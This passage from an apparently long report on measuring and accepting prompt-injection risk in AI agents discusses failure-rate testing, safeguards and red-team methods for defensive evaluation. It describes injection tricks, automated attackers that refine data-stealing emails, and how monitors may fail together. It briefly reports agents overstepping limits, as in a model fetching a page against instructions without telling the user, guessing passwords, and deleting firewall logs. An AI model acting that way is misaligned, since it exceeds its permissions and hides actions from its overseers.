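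Restricting credentials may also deter some attackers, which the calculation leaves out. *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism*, from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California, describes a method that counts deterrence as a separate benefit, in addition to reducing attacks' chance of success and the harm they cause.

### Whether any rate is good enough

People who work on prompt injection disagree about whether an operator should set a tolerable rate at all. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several generations old, it published attack success rates for its Chrome extension. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded with the improved safeguards, down from 7.6% with the old ones. Anthropic warned that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". It also opened the extension to everyone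 on its Max subscription plan.

Calling a risk meaningful doesn't rule out taking it, but how much risk 1% represents depends on the deployment. The table applies the 1% figure to the four examples.

| Deployment | Meaning of 1% | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 1% of cheats succeed | $100 |
| Persona bot | 1% of accidental conflicts go wrong | $400 |
| Coding agent | 1% of campaigns succeed | $200,000 |
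| Email assistant | 1% of mailboxes obey | $5 million |
| Coding agent | 1% of attempts succeed, each independently | $17 million |

Some security specialists think that no failure rate is low enough if a learned behaviour is all that protects something valuable. Willison calls 99% a failing grade, and Rehberger holds that system instructions aren't a security boundary. Sysdig's *The Comprehensive Guide to Prompt Injection Attacks in 2026* (2026) similarly states that any agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta is exploitable, though Sysdig sells security software and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

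The argument holds even if today's rates are low. A measured rate describes the attackers who took part in the test, and a better attacker may turn up later, as one did in the tests on Gemini 4 Argon. If the asset is worth millions, someone has a reason to build one. A tolerable rate of 0.1% then helps little, because the operator can't know whether the model will still meet it next month.

Companies already trust employees with valuable assets, even though criminals sometimes fool them. A payroll clerk who fell for only one fraudulent email in 1,000 would be doing rather well, but a sensible company still doesn't let the clerk send $20 million alone. It requires a second signature, and the bank may call to check. This example supports only the claim that a learned control shouldn't be the sole protection against a very large loss from an attack.

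In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C accepts that prompt injection may be a permanent weakness and treats it as a risk to manage. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the post in December 2025. Willison had argued that a defence should be as complete as the fix for SQL injection. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

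He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends that operators reduce the chance and impact of an attack, then decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. He also advises them to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

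His advice mostly concerns the damage term. An operator should assume that a successful attacker can do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow, and should limit those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. When the email assistant opens a message from a stranger, it should lose access to anything the operator wouldn't give the stranger. This would prevent most of the $5,000 losses, but the assistant could no longer read a stranger's invoice and pay it in one step.

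David C also thinks some uses should wait. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

The Australian Signals Directorate took a stricter position in May 2026 in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (including the NCSC). The guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies warn that current tests vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. Until test methods mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

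The agencies' examples show why they are cautious. In one, an organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to all its files. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, regardless of who asks. The agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, but they don't rely on it alone. They also want permissions that would make the deletion impossible, and a person to review any request to delete logs.

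The agencies probably mean the low-risk rule as a starting point, since they also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and adding access gradually. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the coding agent and probably the email assistant too. It would also make the same document's detailed advice on high-stakes actions unnecessary, such as requiring both a person's approval and agreement between several agents, and issuing credentials only at the moment of use. The agencies don't say what evidence would justify moving beyond low-risk tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals after an incident that it linked to agents behaving in unintended ways.

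These positions are closer than they sound. Willison, David C and the agencies would probably all accept the $50 refund agent and object to the coding agent with $20 million at stake. They disagree most about cases in between, such as the email assistant, where the model provides some of the protection and a successful attack would be serious but not ruinous.

Industrial safety has a middle category for such cases. One scheme used with IEC 61508 treats some risks as unacceptable in any circumstances and others as acceptable as they stand. A company may run the risks in between only if reducing them further is impractical or would cost far more than the improvement is worth. To defend a 0.2% failure rate by that test, the email assistant's operator would have to show both that its model is the best available and that it couldn't reasonably remove the assistant's ability to send data out.

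### What it costs not to deploy

So far the operator has picked the figure for acceptable loss. That figure should depend on what the deployment is worth, because an operator who turns down a useful agent loses its benefits. The cyber agencies put containment ahead of efficiency without estimating how much efficiency organisations would lose.

Suppose the email assistant saves each of its 100,000 users $100 worth of time a year. The total benefit is $10 million, ten times the expected loss at a failure rate of 0.2%. By that comparison, the $10,000 budget is far too strict, and delaying deployment until the failure rate fell to 0.002% would cost users much more than the attacks would.

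The 200 victims may disagree, since each loses $5,000 to a product that saved them $100. But the operator could charge every user another $10 a year and compensate the victims in full. This seems like a good reason to deploy when the losses are financial and affect only a few hundred users at a time. This argument fails if one text can empty every mailbox at once, because $10 per user wouldn't cover $500 million. It also fails for losses that money can't repair, such as the publication of someone's medical letters.

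Whatever an agent would replace also fails sometimes. If a shop's human staff already lose $15,000 a year to refund fraud, an agent that loses $10,000 is an improvement, even if every attempt to cheat it succeeds. Another alternative, which the agencies suggest for repetitive tasks, is to simplify the process or drop it. For example, an office that spends hours a week compiling a report nobody reads could stop producing it.

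An operator can usually restrict an agent's tools instead of giving up the agent. Restrictions often don't reduce a model's usefulness in proportion to how much they restrain an attacker, although Sysdig claims they do. Suppose the coding agent saves the software company $1 million a year with production credentials, and $900,000 without them because an engineer then has to release each change. The credentials add only $100,000 a year in savings. If they also carry a 10% chance of a $20 million loss, the expected loss is $2 million, so the company should keep the agent and withhold the credentials.

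Sysdig considers human approval the strongest of the common defences, but also the first that companies switch off, because it slows everything down. If the engineer reviewing the agent's changes starts approving them unread, the agent in effect has the credentials back, and the company is running the $2 million risk without having decided to.

Waiting a year for a better model would cost this company $100,000, the value of the credentials for that year. That may be worth paying, since attacks on coding agents became much less successful from one Claude model to the next, although attackers' models are improving too. With $20 million at stake, the credentials are worth granting once an attacker's chance of success falls below 0.5%. If the chance stays at 10%, they are worth granting once the company reduces its largest possible loss to below $1 million, which it can start working on now.

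## What testing can show about a failure rate

The software company in the last example can give the agent its production credentials once an attacker's chance of success falls below 0.5%. To check this, someone has to attack the agent many times and count the successes. Even if every attack fails, the true failure rate could still be above zero, but a simple rule gives an upper limit for it.

### The rule of three

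Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes a clean run a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in 20 would show no failures. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the rule of three.

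In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks actions. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/129, or about 2.3%, so the result is compatible with a model that fails in one scenario in 43.

The attackers made ten attempts in each scenario, but these shared a task and a web environment, so they weren't independent. Counting them separately, as 1,290 attempts without a success, would make the bound misleadingly low, at 0.23%. The 2.3% bound also applies only to attackers who get ten attempts, and one who gets 200 might do better.

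Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures with auto mode, while Opus 4.8 failed in one scenario. That failure raises the upper bound only to about 3.6%, so the test can't rank the four models with auto mode on. Without safeguards the models differed widely, with attacks succeeding in 9 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8. The test is good evidence that auto mode stops most of the attacks that get past a model, but it gives only a loose bound on how many still get through.

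The table applies the rule to the email assistant and the coding agent from the previous section, with and without limits on the damage they can do.

| Deployment | Tolerable rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 0.002% of messages | 150,000 messages |
| Email assistant that can't send anything out | 0.2% of messages | 1,500 messages |
| Coding agent that could lose $20 million | 0.1% of campaigns | 3,000 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
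| Coding agent that could lose $200,000 | 10% of campaigns | 30 scenarios, 200 attempts each |

The $20 million agent would need a test with 3,000 scenarios, 75 times as many as the 40 in Anthropic's coding test. At 15 cents per attempt, 600,000 attempts would cost $90,000, which a company with that much at stake could afford. Writing 3,000 scenarios that really differ would probably be harder than paying for the attempts.

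A model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were 0.05%, half the target, it would complete 3,000 scenarios without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would pass 74% of the time. After one failure, the company would need about 4,700 scenarios in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to fix that failure, the earlier clean trials apply only to the old version.

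### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem when manufacturers wanted software to control critical functions. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean test says to someone who starts with no opinion about a program. If the program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, they calculated:

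chance of a further *t* hours without failure = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *t₀* gives 50%. A test without failures therefore supports only even odds that the program will run for as long again without failing. To get even odds of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

The formula works almost as well for messages as for hours. After 150,000 clean test messages, the chance that the email assistant also resists the next 100,000 is 150,000/250,000, or 60%. There is a 40% chance of at least one victim, even though the assistant has just passed its test. (Its operator can accept two.)

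Other evidence, such as a developer's track record, provides only limited assurance. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product *n* times out of *n*, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will do so again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, and the figure holds only if the new product closely resembles the old ones. The same limits apply to a laboratory's good record with earlier models.

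Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that show up often and miss the rare ones. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Customers can safely ignore such a fault unless an attacker discovers it, because the attacker can then trigger it every day.

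Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

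They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. Aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception didn't help NASA. It does help with an email assistant, which might read 50 messages a day for each user, while testers can run thousands of copies in parallel. The targets in the table are also far looser than one in a billion, so the number of trials alone doesn't make them impractical to test.

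Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the test set-up and the "oracle", which decides whether each run passed, were trustworthy. Doubling the number of trials makes up for an injection-test oracle that misses half of the successful attacks at random, but adding trials doesn't help if the oracle never detects data leaking through image links.

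They also rejected the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000. How much a test can support depends on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but likewise recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

One solution, described in 1993, is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers could never claim that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate protection. Limiting the damage an AI agent can do also lowers the reliability it needs. If the email assistant can't send anything out, its operator needs 1,500 test messages without a failure instead of 150,000.

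### Whether two safeguards multiply

If two safeguards fail independently, testing each one separately can show a low combined failure rate with fewer trials than testing the pair directly. Suppose each safeguard misses at most 1% of attacks. Both would then miss at most one attack in 10,000. A tester could show the 1% limit for each safeguard with about 300 trials and no misses, whereas showing a 0.01% limit for the pair directly would take about 30,000.

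Anthropic designed auto mode so that its two defenses "fail independently". The probes inspect what comes in, and the classifier inspects what the agent tries to do. This separation probably helps, but multiplying their failure rates to get a combined rate is valid only if the failures are in fact independent.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes three versions of a program that vote on each answer, each failing once in a million runs. At one run a second, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as about one in 100. To find the actual figure, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes about as many trials as testing the whole system.

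Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same input, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Anthropic's coding results may show a similar pattern. Probes reduced the attempt-level rate by about two-thirds for Opus 5 and by 70% for Opus 4.8, but by less than a tenth for Mythos 5. If the probes' failures were unrelated to the model's, the probes should have stopped about the same share of successful attacks on each model. Perhaps the few attacks that succeed against Mythos 5 are also the hardest for probes to detect, but there were too few to be sure.

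### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

The rule of three requires independent trials, but attacks in a large test often resemble one another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that developers can use to find injections and train a model to resist them. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

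The larger collection, PISmith's, gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons. In one, the most effective of three unfamiliar attack methods succeeded in 47.5% of test tasks after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. The other comparisons used a different model or training method.

The researchers think the tools kept reusing a few tricks. One is to write that the user's task is finished and then supply a new one. Both tools get a reward for variety, but they can earn it just by changing the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed their tool altering capital letters and adding irrelevant text.

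The test covered only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks had already broken them, and the gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The study looked at attacks meant for training, but a test that uses the same kind of tool would have the same weakness.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition with an effective sample size. If each trick appears in *m* versions, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two versions of the same trick, then:

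effective sample = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Suppose the email assistant's 150,000 clean test messages consist of 300 tricks in 500 wordings each. If every wording of a trick gives the same result, *r* is 1 and the effective sample is 300, so the upper bound is about 1% rather than 0.002%. Even if *r* is 0.1, the effective sample is about 2,900 and the bound is 0.1%, still 50 times the target. An operator should therefore ask how many different tricks a test included as well as how many attacks.

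### Different surroundings and later attackers

A clean result also applies only to situations like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. Language models have the same problem. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's three tests, with thinking on and no added safeguards.

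| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 resisted attacks slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, but attacks on it succeeded 66 times as often in the browser as in coding. Some of that gap may be due to the attackers, which were an automated tool in coding and people in the browser. Either way, choosing Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its coding score would have been a mistake, at least without safeguards.

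The choice of benchmark can determine whether a test finds any failures. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, an operator who looked at any other known benchmark would have seen a failure rate of zero.

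Some differences between tests and real use make the tests harsher. Anthropic picked browser environments in which the model always encounters the attack, while a real agent may never open the attacker's page. An operator can't assume that such differences cancel out those that make tests easier than real use.

A clean test result becomes less reassuring over time, because it doesn't cover stronger attackers like the one that beat Gemini 4 Argon. He et al. found that a model can also look much safer in a weak test than in a strong one. After they trained agents on a more varied set of attacks, ready-made injections almost never worked, but attackers that could revise their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

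### How Google estimates the risk

Google tested one realistic theft. An imaginary user mentions a passport or social security number in a conversation with an AI agent, then asks it to summarise the latest email. An attacker wrote that email to get the agent to send the number to an address the attacker controls. The attack counts as a success only if the agent sends the number.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the full method. For each scenario, the researchers create 2,000 conversations with different private data and set some aside for the final test. Automated attackers then refine an email on the rest. One attacker has a second model criticise each draft. Another adds random pieces of text and keeps those that make theft of the private data more likely. The researchers try the resulting emails on 500 unseen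 conversations and report the success rate of the best one.

The attacker may know what the user will ask, for instance because the user requests a summary of unread emails every morning. They may also know roughly which tools and data the agent uses. They don't know the private data or the earlier conversation, so one email has to work on many different victims. While writing it, they can query the model without monitoring or rate limits, and some of the methods use the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

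These assumptions fit a criminal who sends the same email to thousands of people, because the result estimates the share of mailboxes in which one good email would work. Reporting the best email's result rather than the average also makes sense, because a criminal would send the best one. The method may underestimate the danger from an employee who knows what a colleague has been discussing. It probably overestimates the danger to customers in general, because Google tests the model without the guardrails used in its products.

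The attackers found an email that worked in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.0, a model that is now very old. If a newer model resisted the best email in all 500 conversations, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.6% of mailboxes on that email's success rate, but a better email could exceed that bound. Each attack method produced fewer than 20 candidates, so the test has only a small sample of attacks despite its large sample of victims.

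### Forecasting from near misses

Even when a test finds no failures, the injections in it can differ in how likely they are to work. One might have a one-in-a-million chance of working on each attempt and another a one-in-a-hundred chance, even if neither works when the tester tries it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these differences to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

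They estimate the chance that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, either by sending it to the model many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its output. Then they look at the highest chances. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one query in *n* exceeds. They find that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same factor.

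For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 (a chance of about one in 460) and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000 (about one in 60). A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, but by this forecast a large deployment will meet queries that fail quite often.

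Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a test of 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, and the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method also worked fairly well without an attacker, when they forecast which ordinary system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

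A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is accurate enough to reject a model that misses its target by a factor of 100, but not to approve the email assistant, because the true rate could be 0.02% when the forecast is 0.002%. The forecast also depends on only the ten most dangerous queries in the test, so a different sample of queries could change it a lot. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, though they expect the method to work beyond that.

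The largest limitation is that the test queries have to come from the same mix as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledged that real ones may. Their method can estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 similar injections will be, but the estimate doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new trick, because those injections come from outside the tested mix.

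### Logs of accidental conflicts

Accidental conflicts are much easier to measure, because customers don't change their requests to exploit the model. Last month's conversations are usually a fair sample of next month's, and a busy operator has plenty of them. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial launch, though they warn that people may start using a model in new ways.

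The retailer's persona bot encounters 20,000 accidental conflicts a year, and the retailer can tolerate failures in 25% of them. If staff read 100 conflicts at random and found five failures, they could estimate the failure rate at 5%, with an upper bound of about 10%, which is enough to approve the bot. Eleven random conflicts with no failures would also have been enough, since a bot that failed 25% of the time would pass eleven in a row only 4% of the time.

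Finding the conflicts takes more work than judging them. Only 2% of the bot's chats contain one, so staff would have to read about 5,000 chats to find 100. A language model could flag likely conflicts, but it might miss cases where the bot broke a rule and the customer left happy, so staff should also read a random sample of the chats it did not flag.

A deployer can't rely on complaints to find failures, because users may not know that one happened. When Opus 5 fetched a web page against its instructions, it didn't tell the user, and Anthropic learned of it only by monitoring traffic. Through the same monitoring, Anthropic found that an early version of the model had guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. The low rates that Anthropic reports from this monitoring come from its own staff's use, some test transcripts and several versions of the model, so a retailer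 still needs its own logs.

Large samples from real use can also miss a rare, widespread failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite the U.S. Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990. Logs are best for measuring common, inexpensive failures, and much less useful for ruling out a million-dollar accident or a future attack.

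### What to ask about a published rate

An operator who reads that a model failed 0% of the time should ask how the testers tried to make it fail. The table lists five questions about Opus 5's browser result with auto mode.

| Question | Answer for the 0 of 129 result | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did each attacker get? | 10 per scenario | Someone with 200 attempts may succeed where 10 failed |
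| How strong were the attackers? | Professional red-teamers | Someone who has practised against auto mode may do better |
| Were safeguards on? | Yes, probes and an action classifier | With neither, attackers broke 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Which surface did they test? | A browser, in Anthropic's Claude Cowork product | Another company's agent has different tools and tasks |
| When did they test it? | Before the July 2026 release | Attackers have had months to improve |

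The safeguards question matters most to a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5. If the company connects to the model directly and adds no protection of its own, its users might get the setup that failed in 11 scenarios. Claude Cowork users never do, because Cowork always runs with at least the probes on.

If the answers don't match the planned deployment, the operator can run its own test. For the coding agent with losses limited to $200,000, that means 200 attempts at each of 30 scenarios built from the company's own code and tools. At 15 cents an attempt, the computing would cost about $900.
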